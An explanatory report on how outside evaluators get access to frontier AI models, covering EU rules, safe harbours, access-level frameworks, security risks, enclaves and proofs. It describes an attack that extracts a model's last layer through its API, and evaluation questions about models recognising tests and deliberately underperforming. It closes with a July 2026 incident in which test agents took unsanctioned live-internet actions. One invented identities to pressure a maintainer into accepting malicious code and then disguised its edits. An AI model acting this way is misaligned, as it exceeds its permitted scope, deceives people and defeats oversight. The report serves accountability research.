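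The act helps less with AI models than this comparison suggests, because it covers a model only where a large platform or search engine has built it into its service. Two nonprofits, AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics, tried to use the act in early 2024 when they asked Microsoft for data that included the public's use of Copilot, an assistant built on GPT-4. Such records are what researchers studying real-world harm most often lack. But the article covers data, so it gives nobody a right to fine-tune a model or examine its activations.

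Conversations with a chatbot are also more private than most social media posts. Harrington and Vermeulen therefore wanted strict privacy controls and suggested that users could volunteer their own conversations for research. A new law would also have to define who counts as a researcher. The EU's usual definition requires an organisation whose main purpose is research or teaching, which may exclude groups that also campaign.

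An independent body would have its own priorities and would draw on the same small pool of experts as everyone else. It could still improve on the present arrangement by publishing its criteria and explaining its decisions, so that rejected applicants could at least see whether the objection was scientific.

### What happens after someone finds a flaw

Software companies and security researchers have an established routine, coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which a researcher reports a flaw privately, the company fixes it, and the researcher publishes after an agreed period. At an October 2024 workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024), Nicholas Carlini of Google DeepMind said that AI had no such routine. A researcher who finds a flaw in a model that many businesses use through an API may not know whether to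 tell the developer, the businesses or both.

The routine for reporting software flaws also suits AI poorly. A model may give a biased answer in 3% of cases, and the finder and the developer may disagree about whether that counts as a flaw, whereas a program either lets an intruder in or doesn't. Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face presented an adapted process called coordinated flaw disclosure. Developers would publish fuller documentation of what a model is for, automated checks would verify reports, and an adjudication process would settle disputes. The range of reportable flaws would change as new uses became common. Lauren McIlvenny, who directs threat analysis at a Carnegie Mellon security centre, thought AI differed less from ordinary software than many believed. She said about half of the vulnerabilities she had seen in AI systems would disappear if developers followed secure programming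 practices.

A reporting system would also produce evidence for the legal debate. Geiger told the workshop that real examples of research that was abandoned or cut back would greatly help the case for protection. A channel that recorded who reported what, and how the company responded, would at least document cases of retaliation.

### What companies promise in 2026

On January 20, 2026, HackerOne, which runs bug bounty programmes for businesses, published a standard safe harbour for AI research that any business on its platform can adopt and advertise with a banner. The *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* covers tests for any "potential flaw, vulnerability, or unintended outcome", so it includes bias and harmful answers as well as security. A company that adopts it agrees not to sue or report researchers, waives terms that would restrict their research, and will confirm that they acted in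 good faith if someone else sues them. These are most of the legal commitments that Longpre and colleagues had asked for two years earlier.

The statement does not include the technical commitments to keep accounts open, restore suspended ones or provide an independent appeal. A researcher protected from a lawsuit could still lose their account to an automated filter in the middle of a study.

CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* named no frontier developer that had adopted the framework, and reported that OpenAI and Anthropic kept tighter control of their own programmes. OpenAI selects the members of its red-teaming network and decides how much work to commission from them and on what, with some members doing as little as five to ten hours a year. Anthropic's disclosure policy protects tests whose sole purpose is to find a reportable vulnerability.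 Researchers may do only the minimum needed to prove that the vulnerability exists, and must not tell anyone else about it without notice from the company, which says it wants only to coordinate the timing. These terms suit someone who has found a way into a server, but not a study of how often a model gives dangerous advice, which requires thousands of forbidden requests. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI has its own protections.

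HackerOne's text also binds only the company that adopts it, and only for systems it owns or controls. If a bank adopts it for a chatbot that runs on another company's model, a tester has the bank's promise but not the model developer's, and the developer can still close the account.

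## 2025–2026: standards that define levels of access for evaluators

A safe harbour protects people who test a model that is already public. Testing a model before release also requires the developer to share an unfinished product, explain how it works and allow enough time. Since mid-2025, regulators, evaluators and developers have each written down what they expect. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is the most detailed of these documents and is backed by a law.

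### What the EU Code means by adequate access

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if training it took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Experts appointed by the European Commission spent nine months drafting a code on how to meet these obligations. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) set out the part on safety and security in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. In the Future of Life Institute's online edition of the text, *Safety & Security Chapter*, the drafters say they had only 5 to 15 companies in mind.

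Under Appendix 3 of the Code, a developer has its own staff and outside evaluators test the model, and gives both groups the same kinds of resources.

| Resource | What the Code lists |
|---|---|
| Access | Activations, gradients, logits (the raw scores behind a model's probabilities), chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes before it answers) and the version with the fewest safety mitigations, "as appropriate" |
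| Information | The model's specification and system prompt (its standing instructions), relevant training data, test sets and past results |
| Time | Enough to design, debug, run and analyse the tests; for most risks and methods, at least 20 business days |
| Other support | Computing power for long and repeated runs, staff, and engineers to fix bugs that would lower the scores |

The version with the fewest safety mitigations is often a helpful-only model, which has not been trained to refuse harmful requests. An evaluator might ask the public version 200 questions about growing a pathogen. If it refuses 170 and answers 24 of the rest correctly, it scores 12%. The helpful-only version might answer 150 correctly and score 75%. The first score measures how much an ordinary user would learn, and the second how much someone might learn after getting past the refusals. The Code calls for a helpful-only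 model only "if it exists", so a developer without one can offer whichever version has the fewest mitigations.

The Code's glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing the risk, so the access an evaluator should get depends on the test. The glossary does not define "adequate".

The developer makes this judgement first, but before release it must send the EU's AI Office a report on the model that describes the access and resources its own team and the outside evaluators received. Comparing the two gives the AI Office a more concrete basis for questions than the word "adequate" does. For example, it could ask why the staff had gradients and three months while the outsiders had a chat window and a week.

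The 20 business days are an example of suitable time, not a fixed minimum. A developer could defend a shorter period more easily for a familiar, automated test than for a new one that the evaluator still has to build.

### When a developer may go without outside evaluators

The Code allows two exceptions. One applies when a developer searches for qualified evaluators but finds none. The search has to start early, for example with a public call that stays open for 20 business days (separate from the 20 days of testing). If the search fails, the developer can still release the model, but it must count the missing outside tests as an extra source of uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

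The Code does not specify what terms the call must offer. Good evaluators have plenty of work, so an offer of a few days with poor access might attract none of them. A developer could then qualify for the exception partly because its offer was bad.

The other exception covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. The new model must score at most negligibly higher on simple tests of general and dangerous abilities. The developer must also foresee no materially different way for it to cause harm, and know of no difference in its behaviour or safeguards that would materially raise the risk. A smaller and cheaper version of an existing model would often qualify. This leaves evaluators more time for models that are new in some important way.

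The comparison with an earlier model has two weak points. First, the earlier model need not have gone through the Code's full assessment. It can qualify if it was on sale before the Code came out in July 2025, provided the developer knows it well and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. Second, a developer will not know that two models differ in, say, how often they deceive users if it has not looked for that difference. Benchmark scores would not reveal it either, since they measure what a model can do more than what it tends to do.

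### Free access after release

Another part of the Code applies once a model is on the market. Developers promise to give an "adequate number" of outside evaluators free access to the most capable version on sale, its chains of thought, and the version with the fewest safety mitigations. The "similarly safe or safer" exception also applies. Developers must publish their criteria for choosing evaluators, and may set stricter ones for the less protected version. The promise does not mention activations or gradients, so it amounts to generous black-box access.

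Samwald and colleagues also included a safe harbour, under which developers agree not to retaliate against these evaluators, legally or technically, for testing a model or publishing their findings. Technical retaliation presumably includes closing an account, which HackerOne's standard statement does not rule out. Developers also agree not to train their models on the evaluators' work without permission.

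In return, evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse private data, endanger the public or use their findings as a threat. They follow the developer's disclosure procedure, which can delay publication by at most 30 business days unless exceptional circumstances require longer. That is about six weeks, roughly half the 90 days that Longpre and colleagues described as usual.

The protection appears to cover only evaluators whom a developer has accepted. If a doctoral student's application is rejected and she runs the same tests from a personal account, she would still depend on the company's ordinary terms. The measure also concerns systemic risk, so a study of whether a chatbot gives worse loan advice to some ethnic groups might fall outside it. However, the Code allows developers to identify systemic risks to fundamental rights.

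### Who has signed, and what the law requires

The signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to extracts from the Commission's list posted by AI for Less Suffering. In 2025 Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must still comply with the AI Act and demonstrate their compliance in another way.

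CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes a presumption that companies that sign the Code conform to the Act. But according to the Code's opening objectives, following it "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance".

The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) explains that only the AI Office, which is part of the Commission, can enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets the office's procedures and, unlike the Code, is binding. The regulation took effect on August 10, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

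The regulation lets the Commission demand far more than the Code promises to outside evaluators. The Commission can demand access to source code, weights, and the computers that host the model, at every level the developer's own employees have. It can also make the developer switch off any logging that would show what the Commission's testers did, which makes it harder for the developer to adjust a model to the test. Every demand must be appropriate to the purpose of the evaluation and set a deadline. The European Commission's *Article 92* also requires each demand to state the fines for failing to provide access.

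Uuk (2026) commented on an earlier version on behalf of the Future of Life Institute in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*. He welcomed the broad powers but asked for three additions related to access. The final text fully meets one of these requests.

| Request | Final regulation |
|---|---|
| Independent experts should declare their interests | Each expert must make a declaration |
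| The length of an evaluation should match the model's complexity and risk | No rule on length; the Commission decides case by case |
| The Commission should get versions both with and without safety mitigations | No explicit mention, though employee-level access could include both |

These powers belong to the Commission and the experts it appoints, so a university group cannot use them to obtain a model for its own study. By December 2026 the regulation had been in force for less than four months, too short to judge how much access the Commission will demand.

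### The evaluators' own standard

AEF-1 comes from evaluators. Conrad Stosz and colleagues wrote it for the AI Evaluator Forum, and its authors include leaders of METR and of Transluce, another organisation that tests frontier models. Its full title describes it as a set of "minimum operating conditions" for independent third-party evaluations. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) dates the current text to December 4, 2025.

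The conditions cover the evaluator's independence from the developer, its access to the system, and transparency to readers about how the evaluation took place. The access clause requires enough technical access "to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". Where relevant, evaluators should also get the system prompt, information on the training process and data, the developer's earlier test results and a list of known vulnerabilities.

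Under the access clause, the access an evaluator needs depends on the claim it wants to make. An evaluator with only a chat interface can meet the requirement if it makes a modest claim, such as how often a model refuses a fixed set of questions, but not if it claims that the model has no dangerous knowledge.

AEF-1 recommends giving evaluators fine-tuning access when users can fine-tune the model, so that evaluators can do whatever an attacker could. The Code similarly calls for evaluators to match the skills of people who might misuse a model. But evaluators may also need fine-tuning to expose deliberate underperformance, even in a closed model that customers cannot fine-tune.

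Researchers have begun to assess projects against AEF-1. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) applied the standard to real projects, including twelve that could be identified from public documents. It fitted some of them imperfectly because it was written for third-party evaluations of a developer's system. The contracts were also confidential, so the researchers had to judge access and independence by outward signs. This confidentiality also makes it hard for outsiders to tell how widely the standard has been adopted, since a published report may look much the same whether the evaluator's contract includes all of AEF-1's conditions or none.

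### Guidance that leaves more to the developer

The Frontier Model Forum's *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) describes how the Forum's member developers use outside testing. Outside assessors can confirm a company's findings, add independent methods, or supply expertise that the company lacks, both when the company measures a model's abilities and when it checks the safeguards. In the report, developers "may" bring in assessors at the times and to the depth that they find useful, whereas the Code makes outside testing the default and requires developers to justify an exception.

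OpenAI published its own guidance on May 29, 2026, which aiflow's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) summarises. The guidance covers how to test a model's abilities and safeguards, and how to tell whether a result is valid. An article on DEV Community, a site for programmers, describes it as flexible and says it addresses questions such as how to imitate real use, which measures show that a safeguard works, and how to make results reproducible.

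Those questions concern the evaluator's methods rather than what the developer should hand over. Governments have also worked on methods. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, advises third-party evaluators on automated testing on behalf of ten members, including the EU, Britain and the United States. Better methods and better access depend on each other. For example, an evaluator who knows how to check a surprising result still cannot do so if the developer has already closed the account.

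### Three dimensions and three levels

None of these documents gives developers and evaluators a common way to describe the access they have agreed on. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, by Jacob Charnock and four colleagues, proposes one that separates access to the model, information about the model, and time.

Charnock and colleagues divide access to the model into the familiar black-, grey- and white-box levels. They count access to a helpful-only model and control over the safety filters as black-box, since the evaluator still sees only inputs and outputs.

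They divide information into four kinds: training data, how the model is deployed, internal test results and safety mitigations. Access to each can be minimal, substantial or comprehensive. For test results, for instance, a developer might only state that its own findings agree with the evaluator's. It could also describe its methods, sample sizes and margins of error, or hand over full reports and transcripts. Full reports can reveal dangerous facts about a pathogen or a weak safeguard.

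They expect evaluators with one to three weeks to find mostly obvious problems, because that seldom leaves time to build new tests or repeat failed ones. A longer period takes more of the developer's staff time and may delay the release. The developer may also keep changing the model during that period, so that the version it releases is not the one the evaluators tested.

The three dimensions can partly compensate for one another. With log-probabilities, evaluators need fewer samples to get a precise estimate, which helps if time is short. But extensive documentation is of little use to an evaluator who has three days to read it, and some kinds of access have no substitute. For example, Charnock and colleagues think that a backdoor would be very hard to find by questioning a model, even for an evaluator who had seen all the training data.

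They then combine the dimensions into three access levels.

| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model** | Queries before release, checkpoints, a helpful-only version, chains of thought, filters on or off | Fine-tuning, sampling controls, log-probabilities, the filters' responses | Activations, gradients and logits; freer fine-tuning; direct access to the filters |
| **Information** | Topics in the training data, system prompt, assertions about internal tests, how the safeguards work and perform | Detailed test methods, tool configurations, sampling settings | Detailed contents of datasets, full internal reports and transcripts, filter thresholds |
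| **Time** | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| **When it might fit** | A minor update, or a new model with low systemic risk | A significant jump in capabilities | A very large jump, a release decision that depends on the results, or tools that make white-box access safe |

Charnock and colleagues consider AL2 clearly within reach for frontier companies, which have already offered most of its parts at one time or another. They regard AL3 as experimental. They knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box methods on a closed model, though these methods have found hidden behaviour in open ones.

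The advice on when each level fits is partly circular. A company is supposed to choose AL2 for a model that is much more capable than the last one, but finding out how capable it is may be the purpose of the evaluation. Deliberate underperformance in early tests would make this worse, since it could lead to a shallower evaluation. A developer could start with AL1 and deepen the access if a result looks odd, but this would require agreeing in advance on what counts as odd and leaving spare days in the schedule.

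The labels also don't fully match what the levels include. AL1 is described as providing minimal information, but it includes the design and performance of the safety filters, which Charnock and colleagues elsewhere class as substantial information. AL2 is described as grey-box access, but it leaves out activations, some of which they list as grey-box. Anyone who uses the levels in a contract should therefore also list what each level includes.

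### One week with Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, after signing the Code. Before the release, the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, an evaluator that specialises in detecting deceptive behaviour, had about a week to test the model. The table compares this evaluation with AL1, using details from Charnock and colleagues.

| Dimension | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Compared with AL1 |
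|---|---|---|
| Model | Cited as an example of black-box access before release | Same general type, but AL1 has a longer list of items |
| Information | Not itemised | Cannot be rated |
| Time | About a week | About a quarter of the 20 business days |

If an evaluation must meet every requirement of a level, this one falls below AL1 solely because the testers had too little time. It would then receive the same rating as if no outsider had tested the model before release, which is unfair. If the label depends only on the type of model access, the evaluation counts as AL1, but a reader who looks up AL1 will wrongly assume that the testers had four weeks.

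The shortfall in time may be worse than it looks, because some work takes the same amount of time however long the evaluation lasts. If evaluators need four days to connect their tools and fix bugs, they have one day left for testing in a five-day evaluation and 16 days in a 20-day one, so four times as much access gives them 16 times as much testing time.

More time would not have solved every problem, though. Apollo was concerned that the model's low rate of deception might partly reflect its ability to recognise tests. More questions of the same kind could have produced more of the same doubtful evidence. Charnock and colleagues suggest that full internal reports and transcripts could help, and the experiments described earlier suggest that activations could too. The most serious gap may therefore have been in the information available to Apollo rather than the time it had, a distinction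 that a single number for access would not show.

A single rating for each developer would also be misleading. In separate projects to test safeguards, Anthropic and OpenAI gave the British and American government institutes several versions of their safety filters, along with design details, known weaknesses and the filters' scores. Much of that belongs in AL2. Evaluators could avoid this confusion by reporting each dimension separately and stating which conclusions the limits on their access ruled out.

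The short period does not prove that Anthropic broke the Code, because the Code treats 20 days as appropriate for most risks and methods, not all. A regulator would need to know which tests the evaluators ran, whether those tests were new, and whether an exception applied. The Code is still used to compare companies, including some that never signed it. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) compared the Code's requirements with the practices of eight developers, including Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud.

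### Do the access levels match the Code?

Charnock and colleagues believe that their levels correspond to wording in the Code. Its glossary allows for "appropriate" measures that follow best practice, the state of the art, or more innovative methods that go further. They match these three standards to AL1, AL2 and AL3 and conclude that AL1 is the minimum a signatory must provide.

The match is weaker than this suggests. The Code provides for "adequate" access for evaluators, and uses "appropriate" mainly to qualify the list of what that access may include. A measure is "appropriate" if it is suitable and necessary for its purpose, and the three kinds of practice are different ways to meet that standard, not levels on a scale. A developer therefore cannot choose best practice because it is the cheapest if the test needs more. Charnock and colleagues partly concede this when they note that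 neither best practice nor the state of the art is necessarily enough to comply.

The bigger problem is that outside evaluators cannot fine-tune a model at AL1. The Code calls for evaluations that are "at least state-of-the-art". These should bring out a model's full abilities and minimise the risk that it deceives evaluators, and the Code names fine-tuning as one of the methods. The same appendix covers outside evaluators and the developer's staff, so AL2 looks closer than AL1 to the minimum for a full assessment of a new frontier model. A developer could reply that fine-tuning is only an example, or that its own team has already done it. That is reasonable for some risks, but less so when the outside evaluation is meant to check that team's work.

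AL3 has the opposite problem. Charnock and colleagues put activations and gradients beyond the state of the art because outsiders had not yet used them on closed models, but the Code lists both among the things evaluators should get where appropriate. If a test for deliberate underperformance needs activations, a developer cannot justify withholding them by saying that nobody has provided them before.

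The time requirement does not fit the pairing either. AL1 and AL2 both require at least 20 business days, a figure taken from the Code rather than from companies' practice. The glossary defines best practice as the methods developers accept as best, but the evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week.

The levels are still useful as a vocabulary, but a company that provided AL1 and cited Charnock and colleagues would have a poor defence if the AI Office decided that the evaluation had needed more access. Charnock and colleagues say that the Code is open to interpretation, and that they worked from public information, which may not reflect the access evaluators get in practice.

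### Access and confidence are different things

In the same month, Brundage's *The Launch of AVERI* introduced the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a nonprofit that aims to make outside audits of frontier AI effective and universal. A paper on auditing released with the launch proposes another numbered scale, the four AI Assurance Levels. They run from a time-limited audit of one system to continuous checks that should hold up even if the company is trying to deceive the auditor.

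The access levels describe what an evaluator receives, and the assurance levels describe how much confidence other people can place in the evaluator's conclusion. Good access usually raises that confidence, but not always.

An evaluator with black-box access can be quite sure of a narrow claim. If a fixed version of a model refuses all 300 requests drawn at random from a large collection, the evaluator can be 95% confident that it complies with fewer than 1% of the requests in that collection. Access to gradients would add almost nothing to that confidence. But even complete white-box access to one model could leave an evaluator with no idea whether a company applies the same safeguards to every model its staff use internally. Because that is a claim about an organisation, checking it requires records, interviews and perhaps repeated visits.

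METR's evaluation of GPT-5 shows how the scales can differ. METR received the model's chains of thought and a statement from OpenAI that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. Charnock and colleagues count such a statement as a form of information, and AL1 calls for assertions of this kind. But unless METR can examine the internal results itself, the statement provides assurance only to the extent that OpenAI can be trusted.

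## 2025–2026: the security risks of deeper access and how to reduce them

Developers give evaluators less access than these standards recommend mainly for security reasons. An outsider with deep access to a closed model is one more person who might steal its weights, lose them or let an attacker in.

### What developers fear

Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) collected examples of these dangers in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, written for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank.

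The most obvious danger is theft of the model. In February 2023 Meta sent its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the model's weights soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. A rival without the weights can also approximate a model by training another model on its answers, a method called distillation. OpenAI said in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek might have done this with OpenAI's models.

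An evaluator who learns how a company trains its models could also take that knowledge to a competitor. In the nearest example, which involved an insider rather than an evaluator, American prosecutors charged a former Google employee in 2025 with stealing secrets about the company's AI supercomputers. Evaluators may also hold a helpful-only model, which would help a criminal as readily as it helps them.

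Attackers can also exploit honest evaluators by stealing their credentials. In August 2025, Google reported that hackers had stolen the access tokens of Drift, a third-party chatbot that many businesses had connected to their Salesforce accounts, and used them to copy large amounts of customer data. An evaluator's login to an unreleased model would also be an attractive target.

None of these cases involves an evaluator stealing a closed model, though the LLaMA case is the closest to outside evaluation. Hurel and colleagues acknowledge that some of the threats are hypothetical and that companies disclose few incidents. The lack of cases may mean that evaluators have been careful, that few have had anything worth stealing, or that nobody has reported the thefts.

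### What ordinary outputs can reveal

Even an ordinary API can leak part of a model, as Nicholas Carlini and colleagues demonstrated in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). A language model's last layer converts a list of internal numbers, often a few thousand long, into a score for each of tens of thousands of possible next tokens. Because the internal list is much shorter than the list of scores, anyone who collects enough complete sets of scores can calculate some of them from the others. If the internal list had only two numbers, for example, three sets would be enough. An outsider who counts how many sets are independent learns the length of the internal list, which indicates the model's size. With more work, the outsider can reconstruct the last layer up to a mathematical transformation.

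Carlini and colleagues extracted the last layer of two of OpenAI's older models for less than $20, and estimated that doing the same to GPT-3.5 Turbo would cost under $2,000. They warned the companies before publishing, and OpenAI and Google changed their APIs. OpenAI stopped customers from combining adjustable token scores with log-probabilities, which together had made the attack cheap.

The attack recovered one layer out of dozens, far short of a working copy. But the fix removed a function that honest researchers also used, and Bucknall and Trager had wanted a research API to include log-probabilities, among other features. A developer could restore such features for a few evaluators who have signed a contract and whose queries it can count.

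### RUSI's matrix of access and risk

RUSI's taskforce held three online workshops between October and December 2025 and drew on 39 experts from AI companies, evaluators, government and cybersecurity. Google supported the project. The report covers closed models and private or independent evaluators, but not government regulators.

Its main product is a matrix that sets kinds of access against kinds of risk. The report's summary counts six kinds of access and a later chapter seven, while the matrix has eight rows because it separates training data from evaluation results. The seven risks are:

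- model theft
- capability reconstruction, which means learning enough about a developer's methods to build something similar
- model manipulation, such as planting a backdoor
- jailbreaks
- accidental exposure
- stolen credentials
- access that stays open after the evaluation ends.

An extra column covers weaponisation, the real-world harm that may follow from any of these.

Hurel and colleagues rate a combination high if the access is a primary means of attack, without which the attack would be much harder. They rate it medium if the access meaningfully helps, and low if it contributes only a little or indirectly. Of the 47 rated combinations, 13 are high.

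| What the evaluator can do or see | Risks that RUSI rates high |
|---|---|
| Question the model | Jailbreaks |
| Read its internals | Theft, accidental exposure |
| Change its internals | Manipulation, jailbreaks, weaponisation, lasting access |
| See or change its configuration, such as the system prompt | None |
| Training data | Capability reconstruction, accidental exposure |
| Evaluation results | Accidental exposure |
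| Tools and network connections | Lasting access |
| Computing infrastructure | Stolen credentials, lasting access |

Hurel and colleagues consider the ability to change a model's internals the most dangerous kind of access. They rank questioning the model and seeing evaluation results as the least dangerous, although configuration is the only row in their table without a high rating. They describe the ratings as indicative and expect to revise them as evidence comes in.

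A rating measures how much the access would help an attacker. It does not account for how likely the attack is, how much damage it would do, or what other people can already do. Questioning a model is rated high for jailbreak risk, but once the model is on sale every customer can question it, so one more evaluator adds almost no risk. The rating matters more when the model is unreleased or the evaluator has a version without its filters. A developer that refuses ordinary API access because of the high rating would be misusing the matrix.

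### Controls for a low-risk and a high-risk case

An evaluator might send a model 5,000 questions to find out what it can do. The answers could help a rival infer how the developer trained the model, but RUSI rates this risk low, so the proposed controls are light. The developer would approve access on a need-to-know basis, limit the interface to the agreed task and review the pattern of queries. The contract would forbid the evaluator from collecting answers to distil the model. That clause needs careful wording, because the evaluator has to keep transcripts to check its results, and a large archive of transcripts could also be used for distillation.

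The risk of theft is high if the evaluator can read the weights. In that case, Hurel and colleagues suggest keeping the weights in a secure enclave, a protected area of a processor, and blocking exports from the evaluator's workspace. The developer and the evaluator would share responsibility for logging sessions, screening staff and storing transcripts safely. Their contract would protect the developer's intellectual property and require the evaluator to destroy its data afterwards.

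RUSI's list of controls has no entry for model manipulation, even though the matrix rates that risk high for anyone who can change the model. The list mentions sandboxed (isolated) fine-tuning, but in its entry on jailbreaks. A developer can also remove most of the danger by giving evaluators a separate copy to alter, never offering that copy to customers, and deleting it afterwards.

### Protecting the evaluator's tests as well

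Evaluators also need to keep their test questions secret. If a developer sees them, it may train its next model on them, deliberately or because the logs end up in a training dataset. Bucknall, Trager and Michael Osborne (2025) called the problem of protecting both sides' secrets "mutual privacy" in their position paper *Ensuring Mutual Privacy Is Necessary for Effective External Evaluation of Proprietary AI Systems*. They argued that existing arrangements don't protect these secrets adequately, especially the evaluator's, and looked to hardware and cryptography for solutions.

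**Controlled APIs** are a form of structured access. The evaluator submits an operation, such as running 1,000 questions and recording the activations of one layer, and the interface returns the results, up to a daily limit.

The limit can help prevent theft of a model's weights. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte per parameter, takes up 1,000 gigabytes. If at most one gigabyte can leave the system per day, copying the weights would take almost three years. But at about four bytes per token, the same limit allows about 250 million tokens of text out per day, far more than most evaluations need. It therefore does little to prevent distillation, which requires only text.

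A developer can see the questions that evaluators send through a controlled API, and private evaluators, unlike the European Commission, cannot order the developer to switch off its logs.

**On-site work**, which Casper and colleagues had also suggested, requires little new technology. Evaluators can see documents and internals that the company would never send out, but they leave with only the notes and results it has cleared. 杨 reported in *OpenAI新举措*, an article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, that OpenAI may handle its most sensitive outside assessments this way. Lama Ahmad, who is responsible for those assessments, said the company had done so before. The burden falls largely on the evaluators, who must travel and work at the company's convenience, and their tests run on the company's equipment.

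### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave, or trusted execution environment, can in principle protect both sides. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory so that even the machine's administrator cannot read it. An evaluation would go as follows:

1. The developer and the evaluator agree on a program that runs the tests and outputs only certain results, such as a score for each topic. Both inspect its code.
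2. The enclave loads the program, and the processor issues a signed statement of exactly what it loaded. This is called attestation.
3. Each side checks that the statement matches the agreed program.
4. The developer sends the encrypted weights and the evaluator sends the encrypted questions, each with a key that only this enclave can use.
5. The program runs the tests, releases the agreed results and erases everything else.

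The method hides the evaluator's questions from the developer and the model's weights from the evaluator. The program could also use activations or gradients, so evaluators would not be limited to black-box tests.

In *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (2024), Zhu and colleagues found that enclaves slowed most typical language-model queries by less than 7%, and that the slowdown almost disappeared for larger models. But the trillion-parameter model in the example would need at least 13 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each just to hold its weights, so the developer would have to protect many chips and the connections between them.

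The hardware also has weaknesses. *TEE.fail* (2025) described a device, made from parts costing under $1,000, that intercepts traffic between a server's processor and memory and can recover secret keys, including some used for attestation. An attacker needs physical access to the machine, so a developer that keeps it in its own building is at much less risk than the evaluator, whose questions are on it. Putting the machine in a neutral data centre would spread the risk more evenly.

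Enclaves also suit fixed tests better than exploratory research. A researcher who finds something odd will want to run an analysis that nobody approved in advance. Both sides then have to inspect the new code, and the developer may hesitate to approve a program whose output could reveal information about the weights.

### Cryptographic proofs

An evaluator who uses any remote interface also has to trust that the answers come from the right model. A zero-knowledge proof can establish this without revealing the weights. The developer first publishes a short cryptographic commitment, a kind of fingerprint of the weights, so that it can't swap them unnoticed. With each answer, the developer then supplies a proof, which the evaluator can check, that the committed weights produced that answer.

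These proofs take a lot of computing. Sun, Li and Zhang (2024) reported in *zkLLM* that their system could prove one run of a 13-billion-parameter model in under 15 minutes. If the time grew in proportion to size, a proof for a trillion-parameter model would take about 19 hours, while the model would produce the answer itself in seconds.

The evaluator could save money by asking for proofs of a random sample after the developer has submitted all its answers. If the developer had substituted another model for 5% of the answers, 60 random checks would have a 95% chance of catching at least one. At 19 hours each, those checks would take one machine about seven weeks, though several machines could share the work.

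Such a proof does not hide the questions from the developer. It also does not show that the developer's customers use the committed model, unless the developer supplies proofs for answers from its public service too. For now, proofs are practical mainly for small models and occasional checks, while enclaves are closer to meeting the needs of frontier evaluations.

### How evaluators guard what they see

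Technical controls on the developer's side do not prevent an evaluator from revealing something in conversation. METR says its own precautions, as of February 2026, include sorting information into six confidentiality levels, from public to internally siloed. It gives unreleased models animal codenames such as "playful-panda", and only the researchers on an evaluation can see that model's outputs.

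METR trains new staff with mock interviews and keeps a log of slips and near misses. It warns them that they can give away a secret through a calendar entry shown outside a meeting room, a bet on a prediction market or a denial that METR has access to something. Staff log in from approved devices with phishing-resistant credentials, and METR tests its security at least once a year. It has also obtained SOC 2 Type I certification, which is based on a common security audit of whether an organisation's controls are suitably designed at one point in time.

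Some of these rules limit what the public can learn. Outside official communications, METR's staff should avoid broad statements, such as saying that no company has a model close to performing a certain task. This is sensible because such a statement could reveal what several developers have built, but METR's researchers are among the few outsiders who would know if a company did have such a model.

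RUSI's list of controls includes a mandatory security assessment of evaluators before they get access. METR could probably pass one, but a university group with no security staff would find it harder, and meeting the requirement would add to the cost of its research.

### The incidents of July 2026

Hurel and colleagues distinguished deliberate attacks and accidents from misbehaviour by the model itself, and concentrated on risks that people cause. The only risks they rated for an evaluator's tools and network connections were jailbreaks and lasting access. Two months after the report was published, the most serious problems in outside testing came from models that used network connections to act against real targets.

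The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* describes tests comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that an AI agent tries to break into. To measure the models' full abilities, the institute gave the agents access to the open internet and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous hacking requests. On July 28, its security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides the origin of internet traffic. It stopped the tests within an hour.

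AISI had run the challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 proposed a malicious change to an open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers and invented several identities to pressure one of them into accepting the code. When someone challenged the change in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but judged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

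The counts are a poor basis for comparing the models because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used. According to OpenAI's *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol reused a GitHub token that another lab's agent had left in public view.

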